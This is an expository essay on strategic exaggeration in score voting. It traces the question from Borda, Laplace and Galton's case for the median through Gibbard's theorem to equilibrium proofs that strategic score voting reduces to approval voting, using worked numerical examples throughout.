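# Strategic exaggeration in score voting and the case for fixed ordinal grades

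## How score voting works and what a voter gains by exaggerating

In score voting, each voter gives every candidate a number of points on a fixed scale, say from 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Most people know similar procedures from outside politics, such as film sites ranking films by viewers' scores and teachers combining exam marks into a final grade.

Score voting has several names. Electowiki's *Score voting*, a page in a wiki on election methods, uses "range voting" for the theoretical version, in which a score can be any real number from 0 to 1, and "score voting" for real ballots with a limited set of points. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017) call it "evaluative voting" in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*. Hillinger (2005) calls it "utilitarian voting" in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, which recalls the utilitarian rule of picking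 whatever gives the greatest sum of well-being. Under any of these names, if voter *i* gives candidate *j* the score *s<sub>ij</sub>*, then candidate *j*'s total is *S<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *s<sub>ij</sub>*, and the largest total wins. Averages pick the same winner as totals as long as every voter scores every candidate.

Voters score each candidate independently, so a voter may give 10 to two candidates, or to none. Plurality voting, in which each voter marks one candidate, amounts to giving that candidate 1 and all the others 0, and Hillinger arrives at score voting by lifting that restriction. The scale has a minimum and a maximum because, as Macé (2015) explains in *Voting with Evaluations*, a single voter could otherwise dictate the result by writing an enormous number beside a favourite.

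Approval voting is score voting with only two scores, 0 and 1. The voter marks as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins.

### An election in three stages

Suppose a hundred voters score A, B and C from 0 to 10. Sixty think A is very good, B middling and C poor. The other forty prefer B but would be fairly content with A. The table shows the ballots and totals at three stages.

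| Stage | Each of the sixty | Each of the forty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sincere | A 9, B 5, C 2 | B 8, A 6, C 1 | 780 | 620 | 160 |
| Only the forty exaggerate | A 9, B 5, C 2 | B 10, A 0, C 0 | 540 | 700 | 120 |
| Everyone exaggerates | A 10, B 0, C 0 | B 10, A 0, C 0 | 600 | 400 | 0 |

At the first stage, every voter is sincere and gives each candidate a score that matches their opinion. A wins by 780 to 620. Then the forty voters see from the polls that A is ahead and change their ballots to B 10, A 0, C 0. Their opinion of A hasn't changed, but B now wins by 700 to 540. Exaggeration means giving a score more extreme than one's opinion in order to change the result, as these voters did.

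Exaggerating works because a ballot affects the contest between A and B only through the gap between the two scores on it. Each of the forty puts B two points ahead of A when scoring sincerely and ten points ahead when exaggerating. The sixty put A four points ahead in both cases, which gives A an advantage of 240 points. The forty give B an advantage of 80 points if they are all sincere and 400 if they all exaggerate. B can win without all forty exaggerating, because each one who does reduces A's sincere lead of 160 points by eight. If twenty-one exaggerate, B wins by 662 to 654.

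With only two candidates, as Macé observes, a voter who prefers one does best to give that candidate the highest possible score and the other the lowest. A third candidate complicates the choice. The forty voters can safely give A the same score as C only because C has no chance of winning. If the real race were between A and C, they would have good reason to give both A and B a 10, but still no reason to give A a 6. Núñez and Laslier, in *Preference Intensity Representation* (2014), proved a general result of this kind for large electorates.

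If the sixty exaggerate too, and write A 10, B 0, C 0, then A wins again, by 600 to 400. But each total is now just a headcount multiplied by ten, so the ballots no longer show degrees of support. Nobody could learn from them that the forty rather liked A, or that the sixty thought B better than C.

A's return to first place at the end also depends on the numbers in the example. When everyone exaggerates between two candidates, the one with more supporters wins, however strongly anyone feels. Electowiki describes an election in which this would reverse the sincere result: 51 voters rate A at 100 and B at 90, while 49 rate A at 0 and B at 100. Sincere scores elect B by 9,490 points to 5,100. If all 100 voters exaggerate, A wins by 5,100 to 4,900. Supporters of score voting think B is the better winner here because nearly everyone is happy with B, and such cases are the reason to ask voters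 for scores instead of a single cross.

At the middle stage, the sixty are a majority and have followed the instructions on the ballot, yet they get a candidate they rate 5 instead of one they rate 9. They put only four points between A and B, while the forty put the full ten. The forty gain much less than the sixty lose, moving from a candidate they rate 6 to one they rate 8. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) gives a more extreme example. If 98 voters rate A one point above B on a scale from 0 to 100, a single voter who gives B 100 and A 0 makes B win by two points.

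How often voters exaggerate is an empirical question. *Range voting "Encourages honesty"?*, a page on a site that promotes the method, reports that in experiments most voters do not push every score to the top or bottom of the scale. If so, score voting does not turn into approval voting, as some critics expect it to. But this is much less reassuring for the sixty, because an electorate in which most people are honest and a determined minority is not resembles the middle row of the table.

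### What counts as a sincere score

Exaggeration is easy to spot in the example because the example gives everyone's real opinion in points. Actual voters have to convert their opinions into points themselves, and no natural unit, like the metre for length or the kilogram for weight, determines whether "very good" is an 8, a 9 or a 10. Baujard, Gavrel and their co-authors call this the calibration problem. In French field data from 2012, they found that voters used the scale −1, 0, 1 differently from the scale 0, 1, 2, although the second scale is the first with one point added to every score.

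*On the Manipulability of Voting Systems* (2012) defines sincere scoring through utility, a number for how much a voter values an outcome. A voter is sincere when the scores on the ballot equal the voter's utilities. In the standard theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, however, utilities describe choices between gambles, and, as the paper notes, the theory fixes them only up to two constants. Multiplying all of a voter's utilities by the same positive factor, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the preferences they describe.

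The theory does fix the ratios between the gaps in a voter's scores. For each of the forty, A at 6 lies five-sevenths of the way up from C at 1 to B at 8. If these scores are utilities, the voter is indifferent between having A for certain and a lottery with five chances in seven of B and two of C. The ballot B 8, A 6, C 1 records that attitude, and so, approximately, does B 10, A 7, C 0. The theory gives no reason to call one sincere and the other an exaggeration. If the sixty stretch their scores in the same way, to A 10, B 4, C 0, A still wins, by 880 to 640. But stretching cannot produce the ballot B 10, A 0, C 0, because it gives A the same score as C, whom the voter thinks far worse.

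A drawback of stretching scores to fill the scale is that a candidate's score then depends on who else is standing. Hillinger discusses an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Two voters value *x* at 1, *y* at 0.9 and *z* at 0, while a third values *y* at 1, *x* at 0.5 and *z* at 0. Candidate *y* wins by 2.8 to 2.5. If *z*, whom all three rank last, drops out and the voters stretch their scores again, the first two give *x* 1 and *y* 0, the third does the reverse, and *x* wins by 2 to 1.

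Hillinger replies that voters should score each candidate against the scale itself, as one measures sticks against a metre rule, so that removing *z* changes nothing. This is a good reply if voters have a fixed scale in mind. Hillinger also concedes that voters have a strong incentive to use the whole scale when there are only two candidates.

When there are only two scores, the difficulty is different, because a voter can choose among several sincere ballots. *How long is a piece of string?* (2017), a study of approval voting for several seats, treats a whole class of ballots as sincere. With *m* candidates, a voter has *m* + 1 sincere approval ballots, one for each place in their order of preference where the line between approved and unapproved could fall. Each of the forty voters therefore has four: approve nobody, B alone, B and A, or all three. Which of these sincere ballots they cast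 can decide the election.

### Sums, means and medians

Whether it makes sense to add scores depends on the kind of scale they come from. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) draws the distinction that most later writers use. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, gives only an order. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees, equal differences stand for equal amounts. Printing digits on a ballot does not make a scale of opinion truly numerical, since it would have to be at least an interval scale.

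Stevens asked whether each statistic still holds after every renumbering that the scale permits. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of scores, holds only if the renumbering changes just the unit or the zero point. The median, which is the middle score when the scores are listed from lowest to highest, holds after any renumbering that keeps the order. Suppose three voters grade X as Good, Good and Good, and Y as Fair, Fair and Excellent. If Fair, Good and Excellent count as 1, 2 and 3, X has the higher total, 6 to 5. If they count as 1, 2 and 5, which keeps the same order, Y has the higher total, 7 to 6. The median grade is Good for X and Fair for Y in both cases.

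Stevens accepted adding ordinal numbers because it often gives useful results, though he said the sums go wrong to the extent that the steps between the numbers are unequal. A defender of score voting can also say that points are votes, not measurements, so adding them is no stranger than adding goals. This is a reasonable defense of score voting as a rule for choosing a winner, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the candidate with the highest total is the one the electorate values most.

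When the hundred voters are sincere, A's median score is 9 and B's is 5. If the forty change their scores to B 10 and A 0, neither median moves, because their scores for B were already above B's median and their scores for A were already below A's. A wins in both cases. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* makes the general point that voters placed like the forty gain nothing by exaggerating under a median count, whereas exaggerating under a sum helps nearly everyone who does it.

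Voters nearer the middle are not so powerless. Take three voters:

- One gives A 9 and B 4.
- One gives A 7 and B 8.
- One gives A 3 and B 6.

A's median is 7 and B's is 6, so A wins. But the voter who gave A a 7 and B an 8 prefers B, and can lower A's score to 0. A's median then falls to 3, and B wins. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025), which compares rules for allocating money by vote, describes the same mechanism. It explains that only the central ballots move a median, whereas every ballot moves a mean, but that a median can change a lot when there are large gaps between the values.

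Whether a voter gains by exaggerating depends largely on what the voter wants. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains that people who want a median estimate to come out close to their own view have the best chance if they state what they really think. The voter who lowered A to 0 wanted only for B to finish ahead and did not care whether A's final grade was accurate.

### Three restrictions on free points

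Proposals to curb exaggeration often combine several changes that it helps to consider separately. Macé describes a voting system as two choices, the set of evaluations that voters may use and the rule for combining them. Reformers can change the number of steps on the scale, the meaning of the steps, or the rule for combining evaluations without changing the other two.

Shortening the scale limits how much a voter can gain by exaggerating. On the scale from 0 to 10, each of the forty voters widens the gap between B and A fivefold, from two points to ten. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, the nearest sincere ballot gives B 2 and A 1, so exaggeration can only double the gap, from one point to two. Baujard and colleagues worry that long scales might give strategic voters even more power over honest ones.

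Some people conclude that 0 and 1 should be the only scores. *Generalizations of Divisor Methods to Approval and Score Voting* (2017) reports that argument but rejects it, saying that voters should always be free to give "suboptimal" scores. Allowing only 0 and 1 also loses information. If the forty's scores of 8 for B and 6 for A are rounded to 0 or 1, both become 1, and a sincere voter can no longer express a preference between the two. Nor would the limit end tactical voting. If the sixty approve both A and B while the forty approve B alone, B wins by 100 to 60, and every ballot is sincere.

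One answer to the calibration problem is to give the steps shared verbal meanings. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, want grades to serve as a common language, like the marks in a school or a wine competition. For them, a grade expresses a judgment of merit, not a utility, so a judge may dislike a wine and still grade it highly. If voters share such a language, "Good" has a public meaning that a 7 lacks, and a voter who writes "Reject" beside a candidate they think is good is plainly misstating their judgment. Voters can still do this, and if officials turn the grades into numbers and add them, as firms do with customer surveys that run from excellent (+2) to bad (−2), the misstatement helps the voter as much as it did before.

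Counting by order, for example by taking the median, changes how votes are counted. It doesn't require grades expressed in words, so officials could apply it to scores from 0 to 100. It limits how much an extreme score can affect the result, but leaves voters as unsure as before about what a score means.

Majority judgment, Balinski and Laraki's method, combines a short list of named grades with a count by medians. It therefore contains all three restrictions, so when it performs well in an election, we cannot tell which of them is responsible. How much each restriction achieves, and what drawbacks it has, is a question that recurs throughout the rest of the subject, from Laplace's time to the present.

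## Laplace, Borda and Galton on points, averages and medians, 1784 to 1907

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described free scoring in a 1795 lecture, but only as a step in an argument about how to count ballots on which voters rank the candidates without scoring them. The engineer Jean-Charles de Borda had presented that problem to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, and the Academy published his memoir in 1784.

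### Borda's points for places

In *On elections by ballot*, Borda criticized plurality voting with an example of 21 electors choosing among three candidates. Eight vote for A, seven for B and six for C, so A wins, although the other thirteen electors all rank A last. He compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

His remedy was to have electors rank the candidates and to give points for each place. With three candidates, a first place earns 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1. In his example, one of A's supporters puts B second and the other seven put C second. B's supporters all put C second, and C's all put B second. The totals are 37 for A, 42 for B and 47 for C, which reverses the plurality order.

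Borda justified equal steps between places by arguing that the candidate in the middle could stand anywhere between the other two in an elector's opinion, and that nobody has a reason to put that candidate nearer to one than to the other. This is an argument from ignorance. An elector who thinks A and B are both superb and C is hopeless submits the same ranking as one who thinks only A is good.

Borda also showed that his totals have a meaning that doesn't depend on degrees of merit. If the electors vote on each pair of candidates separately, each candidate is in two contests, and A gets 16 votes overall, B 21 and C 26. Each of these figures is the candidate's original total minus 21, one point for each elector.

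### Laplace's derivation

Laplace tried to derive the equal steps from the theory of probability. In *Leçons de mathématiques données à l'École Normale en 1795*, he asked his audience to imagine that each voter has an urn holding an unlimited supply of balls. For each candidate, the voter takes out a number of balls proportional to the candidate's merit and writes that number on the ballot. Laplace thought it clear that the assembly prefers the candidate with the largest sum. In *The Analytic Theory of Probabilities*, whose third edition appeared in 1820, he limited merit to a range from 0 to a maximum, here called *R*, which makes the imaginary ballots the same as those of score voting.

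The real ballots give only an order, so Laplace averaged over all the sets of numbers that fit it, treating each set as equally likely. This amounts to drawing *n* numbers independently, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *R*, and then sorting them. He then needed the average value of the lowest number, the second lowest and so on.

In Laplace's method with two candidates, if the higher score is *x*, the lower one can lie anywhere from 0 to *x*, so each value of *x* has a weight proportional to *x*. The higher score therefore averages ∫*x*² d*x* divided by ∫*x* d*x*, both taken from 0 to *R*, which is (*R*³/3) ÷ (*R*²/2), or 2*R*/3. The lower score averages half of that, *R*/3.

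For any number of candidates, there is a shortcut that avoids the integrals. Mark *n* + 1 points at random on a circle of circumference *R*. They divide it into *n* + 1 arcs, and since no arc differs from the others in how it arose, each has an average length of *R*/(*n* + 1). Now cut the circle at one of the points and straighten it into a line from 0 to *R*. The remaining *n* points are independent random draws on that line, and the *k*-th lowest lies *k* arcs from the start. Hence:

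average of the *k*-th lowest score = *kR*/(*n* + 1)

With three candidates, the averages are *R*/4, *R*/2 and 3*R*/4. Multiplying every score by 4/*R* cannot change the winner, and it turns these averages into 1, 2 and 3, which are Borda's points.

The equal steps depend on the voter's freedom to score each candidate separately. Laplace also considered judges who must decide which of several causes produced an event. The probabilities each judge assigns must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. With three causes, his formula gives averages of 2/18, 5/18 and 11/18, so the top step is twice the bottom one. He rejected this rule for elections because one candidate's merit does not reduce another's.

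The derivation also assumes that a voter is as likely to rate a candidate near zero as near the maximum. Laplace offered no evidence for this. If voters thought well of most candidates, the scores would bunch towards the top and the average steps would generally be unequal.

### Why Laplace rejected the method

Laplace derived Borda's points but advised against using them. He wrote that the method would be the best if electors ranked candidates by merit alone, but that even the most honest electors are often swayed by other considerations and put their favourite's most dangerous rivals in the last places.

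The election of a hundred voters in the previous section shows the effect. Converted to rankings, sixty ballots are A, B, C and forty are B, A, C. If first, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points, A beats B by 160 to 140. If the forty voters move A below C, A falls to 120 and B wins with 140. This doubles the gap between B and A on each of their ballots, from one point to two. With free scores from 0 to 10, the same voters could widen the gap fivefold, so Laplace's objection to Borda's method applies with more force to score voting.

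Laplace also complained that the tactic gives a great advantage to candidates of mediocre merit. Suppose that W, X and Y are strong candidates with 35, 33 and 32 supporters, and that all hundred voters think Z the worst of the four. The places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If every voter puts their favourite first and the two strong rivals in the last two places, Z comes second on every ballot and wins with 200 points. W gets 105 points from supporters and at most one from each of the other 65 voters, for a maximum of 170, and X and Y can do no better.

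This danger comes from ranking. A voter who moves a rival down a list has to move someone else up, whereas in score voting the same voter can give 0 to Z as well as to the rivals. Laplace did not discuss this difference. Balinski and Laraki (2011) point out in *Election by Majority Judgment* that he used free scores only to deduce Borda's method, which he then rejected as open to manipulation. He never assessed score voting as a procedure an assembly might adopt.

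In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace favoured election by absolute majority, in which a candidate needs more than half the votes. This ensures that no candidate rejected by a majority can win. He conceded that it could mean endless rounds of voting, but said that in practice a majority soon unites behind someone because voters want to be finished. The Academy had already noted, in its summary of Borda's memoir, that in repeated ballots some voters end up choosing only among the candidates they think can win, so Laplace's alternative was also open to tactical voting.

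### The Academy and Napoleon

According to a popular story, the Academy adopted Borda's method at once and Napoleon ended its use. Electowiki's *Borda count* says the Academy used it from 1784 until Napoleon "quashed" it in 1800, and Dasgupta and Maskin also write that the Academy adopted it quickly.

*The French Connection*, Barnett's history of voting theory in the period, gives a different account. The National Institute, which was then replacing the royal academies, began using the method for membership elections in 1795 on the recommendation of the historian and statesman Pierre Daunou. Napoleon became a member while the method was in force and later served briefly as the Institute's president. In March 1800 he asked for a review of the voting system. Daunou carried out the review and in July 1801 presented a report highly critical of the method he had once recommended, but the Institute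 went on using Borda's points for some kinds of election. On this evidence, Napoleon prompted the review but did not abolish the method.

Daunou objected that the order of two candidates can depend on how many others are standing and where voters rank them. He also wrote that electors at the Institute had deliberately put their favourite's strongest competitors at the end of their lists. Borda is said to have answered the charge that his method could be manipulated with "My scheme is intended only for honest men", which Barnett quotes from a book of 1919. He cannot have been answering Daunou's report, since he died in 1799.

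In his 1795 lecture, Laplace merely called the method inferior to the usual ones. By 1820 he wrote that experience had led the institutions that adopted it to give it up. He gave no figures, so his account does not show how many electors ranked tactically or how often they changed a result.

### Galton's case for the median

Laplace and Borda assumed that an assembly should add up its members' opinions. The English scientist Francis Galton challenged this in February 1907, in a letter to the journal *Nature* headed "One Vote, One Value". His biographer, the statistician Karl Pearson, describes the letter in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. It concerned juries fixing damages and councils or committees deciding how much to spend on some purpose. Each member has a figure in mind, and all ought to have equal authority.

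Galton rejected the average because it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a phrase Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*. Suppose five jurors propose awards of £100, £110, £120, £130 and £1,000. The mean is £292, more than twice what any of the first four proposed, and the median is £120. If the last juror proposes £2,000 instead, the mean rises to £492 and the median stays at £120.

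Galton's argument for the median was that a majority opposes every other figure. Three of the five jurors think £125 too high, and three think £115 too low. At £120, two jurors would like more and two would like less. In *The Ballot-Box*, a later letter to *Nature*, Galton (1907) called this his principal contention and declined to enter the technical debate about means and medians. His case therefore rests on each juror's equal authority, so he did not need to show that the median lies closer to a correct award.

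In the same letter, Galton added that removing one value shifts the median by only half a place. If the last juror drops out, the median moves from £120 to £115, halfway between the two middle figures, while the mean falls from £292 to £115. Such swings matter most in small groups. Galton had recently analysed about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox, and in a group of that size, raising one figure by 1,000 would move the mean by only 1.25.

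A committee can estimate its median without asking anyone for an exact figure. In a paper of 1899, which *Statistical Investigations* summarises, Galton proposed naming two sums and taking three shows of hands: for less than the smaller sum, for an amount between the two, and for more than the larger. He then estimated the median by assuming that opinions follow the bell-shaped normal curve. Members only have to say whether a sum is too high or too low, which is a judgment of order.

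Galton's crank may sincerely want £1,000, but the mean also gives reasonable jurors a motive to exaggerate. Suppose the fifth juror wants £150. An honest answer produces a mean of £122, while an answer of £290 produces £150. Under the median, both answers leave the award at £120. The juror could change it only by naming less than £120, which would move it further from £150.

The other four jurors can exaggerate too. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, found that when everyone tries to steer an average on a scale with fixed ends, each voter typically chooses one end or the other. Suppose a rule caps awards at £1,000 and the fifth juror actually wants the full amount. The other four answer £0 each, and the award is £200. No juror can then bring the award closer to their own figure by changing only their own answer. Renault and Trannoy see similar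 behaviour in France, where firms may divide a training tax among colleges and courses, but small firms in particular usually give all of it to one institution.

Renault and Trannoy nevertheless defend the mean, because it takes account of how far apart opinions are. If three jurors want £0 and two want £1,000, the median is £0 and the mean is £400, and strategic voting changes neither. In a group this divided, the mean produces a compromise where the median would give one side everything. Galton could reply that three of the five jurors think £400 too high. But his premise of equal authority does not settle the dispute, because the other two could say that a rule that ignores the size of their claim gives them no authority.

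Both sides of this argument assume that the group is choosing a single quantity. Every possible award lies on one line, and a juror can object only that the figure is too high or too low. An election among several candidates is a different problem. Voters could score each candidate, as Laplace imagined, and officials could then compare the candidates' medians. Balinski and Laraki, who trace their approach to Laplace and Galton, built majority judgment on that combination a century later and proved theorems about its resistance to manipulation. Galton's argument does not extend to such elections. Of the three voters in the previous section who scored A at 9, 7 and 3 and B at 4, 8 and 6, two prefer B, yet A has the higher median. A majority therefore opposes the median winner, which cannot happen with the jury's award of £120.

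## The proof that strategic voters use only the ends of the scale, 1973 to 2014

Galton's median gives jurors no reason to exaggerate because each juror wants the award to be as close as possible to their own preferred figure. Voters choosing among three or more candidates, however, may rank them in any order. In 1973 the American philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that hardly any voting procedure can then guarantee that voting honestly is always in a voter's interest, and almost nobody would want the few that can.

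### Gibbard's theorem

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson wrote in 1961 that a procedure immune to strategic voting seemed unlikely to exist, but their proof covered only one family of procedures. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that in any procedure that leaves nothing to chance and has at least three possible outcomes, either one voter is a dictator, able to secure any outcome whatever the others do, or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misrepresenting their preferences.

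This theorem is about voters who rank the candidates, but its conclusion extends to score voting because Gibbard derived it from a broader theorem about what he called game forms. A game form, as Vlek (2009) explains in *Allan Gibbard*, is any scheme that makes an outcome depend on people's actions, and scoring candidates on a ballot is such an action. A strategy is dominant if it serves a voter at least as well as any alternative, whatever everyone else does. Gibbard showed that when three or more outcomes are possible, only a dictatorship gives every voter a dominant strategy for every order of preference. So no definition of sincere scoring can ensure that a sincere ballot is always the best one, because such a ballot would be a dominant strategy.

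In score voting, the best score to give a candidate can depend on how others vote. Suppose a voter prefers A to B and B to C, and scores them from 0 to 10. If the other voters' totals are A 50, B 55 and C 0, this voter can make A win only by giving B fewer than 5 points. If the totals are A 0, B 50 and C 55, the voter can make B win only by giving B more than 5, so no score for B works in both cases.

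Using chance can remove the incentive to lie, but not in an attractive way. Officials could draw one ballot at random and elect the candidate it puts first, or draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody gains by lying under either procedure, but the first could elect someone with a single supporter, and the second could exclude the most popular candidate before the vote. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, showed that every procedure under which nobody gains by lying is a random mixture of procedures in which only one voter can affect the outcome and procedures in which only two outcomes are possible.

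The theorem shows that opportunities for manipulation exist, but not how often they arise. As Vlek notes, voters may be too ill-informed or too scrupulous to take them. The theorem applies to elections decided by medians as well as those decided by sums, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. To compare the rules, we need to know what form manipulation takes under each and how far it can change the result.

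### What a ballot is worth in a large election

A single ballot affects a large election only when two candidates are practically tied for first place. The economists Roger Myerson and Robert Weber built a model of strategic voting on this fact in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (1993). In the model, a voter attaches a utility *u<sub>i</sub>* to the victory of each candidate *i* and has a belief about each pivot probability *p<sub>ij</sub>*, the chance that one ballot decides a tie for first place between candidates *i* and *j*. The model leaves out ties among three or more candidates because they are much rarer.

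The crucial assumption is that a ballot's chance of changing the winner from *j* to *i* is proportional to the gap between the scores it gives them, *b<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>j</sub>*. This is plausible when there are many voters. A ballot that puts A ten points ahead of B changes the result if B leads by fewer than ten points among the other voters, while a ballot with a four-point gap changes it only if B leads by fewer than four. In an electorate of thousands, a lead of three points is about as likely as a lead of eight, so the larger gap is decisive about two and a half times as often.

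Compared with abstaining, the expected gain from a ballot is then a sum over all pairs of candidates:

expected gain = Σ (*b<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>j</sub>*) *p<sub>ij</sub>* (*u<sub>i</sub>* − *u<sub>j</sub>*)

Each score appears in this sum once for every rival. Collecting the terms that contain *b<sub>i</sub>* turns the formula into Σ *b<sub>i</sub>R<sub>i</sub>*, in which

*R<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *p<sub>ij</sub>* (*u<sub>i</sub>* − *u<sub>j</sub>*)

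Weber (1995), in *Approval Voting*, calls this quantity the voter's "prospective ranking" of the candidate. It does not depend on the ballot, so every extra point for candidate *i* adds the same amount, *R<sub>i</sub>*, to the expected gain. If *R<sub>i</sub>* is positive, the voter should give the maximum score, and if it is negative, the voter should give no points. A middle score is optimal only when *R<sub>i</sub>* is zero, because then all scores are equally good.

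A voter values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. If two candidates tie for first place, they are A and B with probability 0.5, B and C with probability 0.3, and A and C with probability 0.2. For B, the calculation is 0.5 × (6 − 10) + 0.3 × (6 − 0) = −0.2, so B should get 0. If the probability is instead 0.4 for B and C and 0.1 for A and C, the result is 0.5 × (6 − 10) + 0.4 × (6 − 0) = 0.4, so B should get 10. The voter's opinion of B is the same in both cases. The table gives the expected gain from three ballots. It leaves out the tiny probability that any tie occurs, which scales all the figures equally.

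| Ballot | AB 0.5, BC 0.3, AC 0.2 | AB 0.5, BC 0.4, AC 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A 10, B 0, C 0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| A 10, B 6, C 0 | 38.8 | 32.4 |
| A 10, B 10, C 0 | 38.0 | 34.0 |

The sincere ballot, in the middle row, is never the best, but this voter loses only 3% of the possible gain by casting it in the first case and about 5% in the second. The loss is small because the reason to score B low (B might beat A) nearly cancels the reason to score B high (B might beat C). When the polls leave only A and B in contention, the reason to score B high disappears. If any tie is certain to be between those two, the sincere ballot is worth 16 and the ballot A 10, B 0, C 0 is worth 40. Exaggeration therefore helps most when everyone knows who the front-runners are.

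In general, a voter should give a candidate the top score if they value that candidate above the average of the rivals, with each rival weighted by the probability of a tie with the candidate. The voter values B at 6, which is below the average of 6.25 in the first case and above the average of about 5.6 in the second. A voter who has no idea which ties are likely, and treats them all as equally probable, should give the top score to every candidate they value above the average of the field.

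Weber describes a voter who values three candidates at 10, 5 and 0 and thinks a tie between the first two is most likely, with probability 0.7, against 0.2 for the first and third and 0.1 for the second and third. Under Borda's method, with 2, 1 and 0 points, this voter should give the middle point to the candidate they like least, because *R* is −3 for the second candidate and −2.5 for the third. If the voter can score each candidate separately, both get 0. Strategic score voters in this example can therefore exaggerate their opinions without reversing any of them, unlike the electors who annoyed Laplace and Daunou.

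In Myerson and Weber's voting equilibrium, every voter casts the best ballot given the pivot probabilities, which are shared beliefs about likely ties. Those beliefs must fit the resulting totals, so a candidate expected to do badly is much less likely to tie for first place than one expected to do well. Myerson and Weber proved that at least one equilibrium always exists, and often there are several.

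Weber's *Approval Voting* gives an example with three candidates, here called X, Y and Z. Thirty percent of voters value them at 10, 9 and 0, another 30% at 9, 10 and 0, and the remaining 40% at 0, 0 and 10. Under plurality voting, there is an equilibrium in which everyone votes for their favourite and Z wins with 40%, although 60% of voters consider Z the worst. Approval voting has no equilibrium in which Z is the only likely winner. It has one in which X wins, one in which Y wins, and one in which all three tie. In the three-way tie, a third of X's supporters also approve Y and a third of Y's also approve X, so 40% of voters approve each candidate.

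For this to happen, X's supporters have to be indifferent about approving Y. They lose 1 if their vote makes Y beat X and gain 9 if it makes Y beat Z, so a tie between X and Y must be exactly nine times as likely as one between Y and Z.

### Why score voting becomes approval voting

Myerson and Weber's *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* compares plurality voting, approval voting and Borda's method. Dhillon and Mertens remarked on free scores in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), where they studied a rule that stretches each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them. They observed that, except perhaps in very small groups, voters who wanted the greatest effect would give every option either 0 or 1, which would turn the rule into approval voting. Matías Núñez and Jean-François Laslier developed this remark into a theorem in *Preference Intensity Representation*, using Myerson and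 Weber's model.

The proof treats a voting rule as a list of allowed ballots whose points officials add up. A ballot that gives every candidate the same score has no effect on who wins. Any other ballot is extremal if it is not a mixture, or weighted average, of other allowed ballots. With three candidates and whole-number scores from 0 to 10, there are 1,331 possible ballots. Eleven give every candidate the same score, six are extremal, and the other 1,314 are mixtures. The extremal ballots are those that use both 0 and 10 and no other score.

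The ballot A 10, B 6, C 0, for example, is 60% of A 10, B 10, C 0 and 40% of A 10, B 0, C 0. With four candidates, the ballot 10, 7, 3, 0 is 30% of a ballot with one candidate at 10, 40% of a ballot with two at 10 and 30% of a ballot with three at 10. The weights are the gaps between neighbouring scores, divided by ten.

Because the expected gain is linear, the gain from a mixture is the same weighted average of the gains from its parts. In the second column of the table, 0.6 × 34 + 0.4 × 30 = 32.4, which is the value of the sincere ballot. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so some extremal ballot is always at least as good as the mixture. The mixture can be a best choice only if every ballot in it is a best choice.

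A voter who leaves one end of the scale unused does even worse. One-fifth of the ballot A 10, B 6, C 2 amounts to A 10, B 10, C 10, which has no effect because it gives every candidate the same score. Núñez and Laslier prove that ballots leaving an end unused never occur in equilibrium.

Suppose that, in some equilibrium, a thousand like-minded voters all give A 10, B 6 and C 0. If six hundred of them raise B to 10 and the other four hundred lower B to 0, B still gets 6,000 points from the group, and the totals for A and C do not change. Each possible tie is as likely as before, so no other voter has a reason to vote differently, and the thousand voters are just as well off. Repeating this for every group that uses middle scores leads to an equilibrium with the same likely winners in which every ballot uses only the ends of the scale.

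These extremal ballots are approval ballots with each 1 replaced by a 10. Multiplying every score by ten does not change the winner or anyone's best choice. Each equilibrium of score voting therefore has a counterpart under approval voting, and vice versa, with the same beliefs and the same likely winners. This holds whether the scale has three steps or a hundred and one.

The theorem allows middle scores in an equilibrium, but they aren't reports of opinion. Consider the three-way tie among X, Y and Z with scores from 0 to 3. All of X's supporters could give Y one point, instead of a third of them approving Y, and Y's supporters could do the same for X. Every candidate would then have 120 points per hundred voters. But X's supporters value Y at 9 out of 10, so the nearest sincere score is 3. The one point they give reflects how often a vote for Y would hurt X, and very little of how much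 they like Y.

Giving each voter a fixed budget of points to divide among the candidates, as in cumulative voting, does not stop exaggeration. A ballot that divides ten points into 6, 4 and 0 is equivalent to 60% of a ballot with all ten on the first candidate plus 40% of a ballot with all ten on the second. The extremal ballots put all ten points on one candidate, so for strategic voters cumulative voting is equivalent to plurality voting. Smith (2005), an advocate of score voting, reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, which finds that the voter should put everything on the better of the two front-runners.

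Strategic voting has worse results under cumulative voting than under score voting. Núñez and Laslier show that under cumulative voting any candidate can win in some equilibrium, except one who would lose a majority vote against every other candidate. A candidate can win this way if voters believe that the two front-runners are that candidate and a weaker opponent. A majority can also lose by splitting its votes between similar candidates, as it can under plurality voting. In the 1970 New York Senate election, held under plurality voting, the conservative James Buckley won with 39% while two more liberal candidates shared the other 61%.

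The two results differ because approval voting allows extremal ballots that plurality does not. A voter can fully support two candidates, which no mixture of plurality ballots can do, so moving from plurality to approval voting may change the possible winners. Adding steps between 0 and 1 only adds mixtures of the approval ballots voters could already cast.

### Elections with few voters

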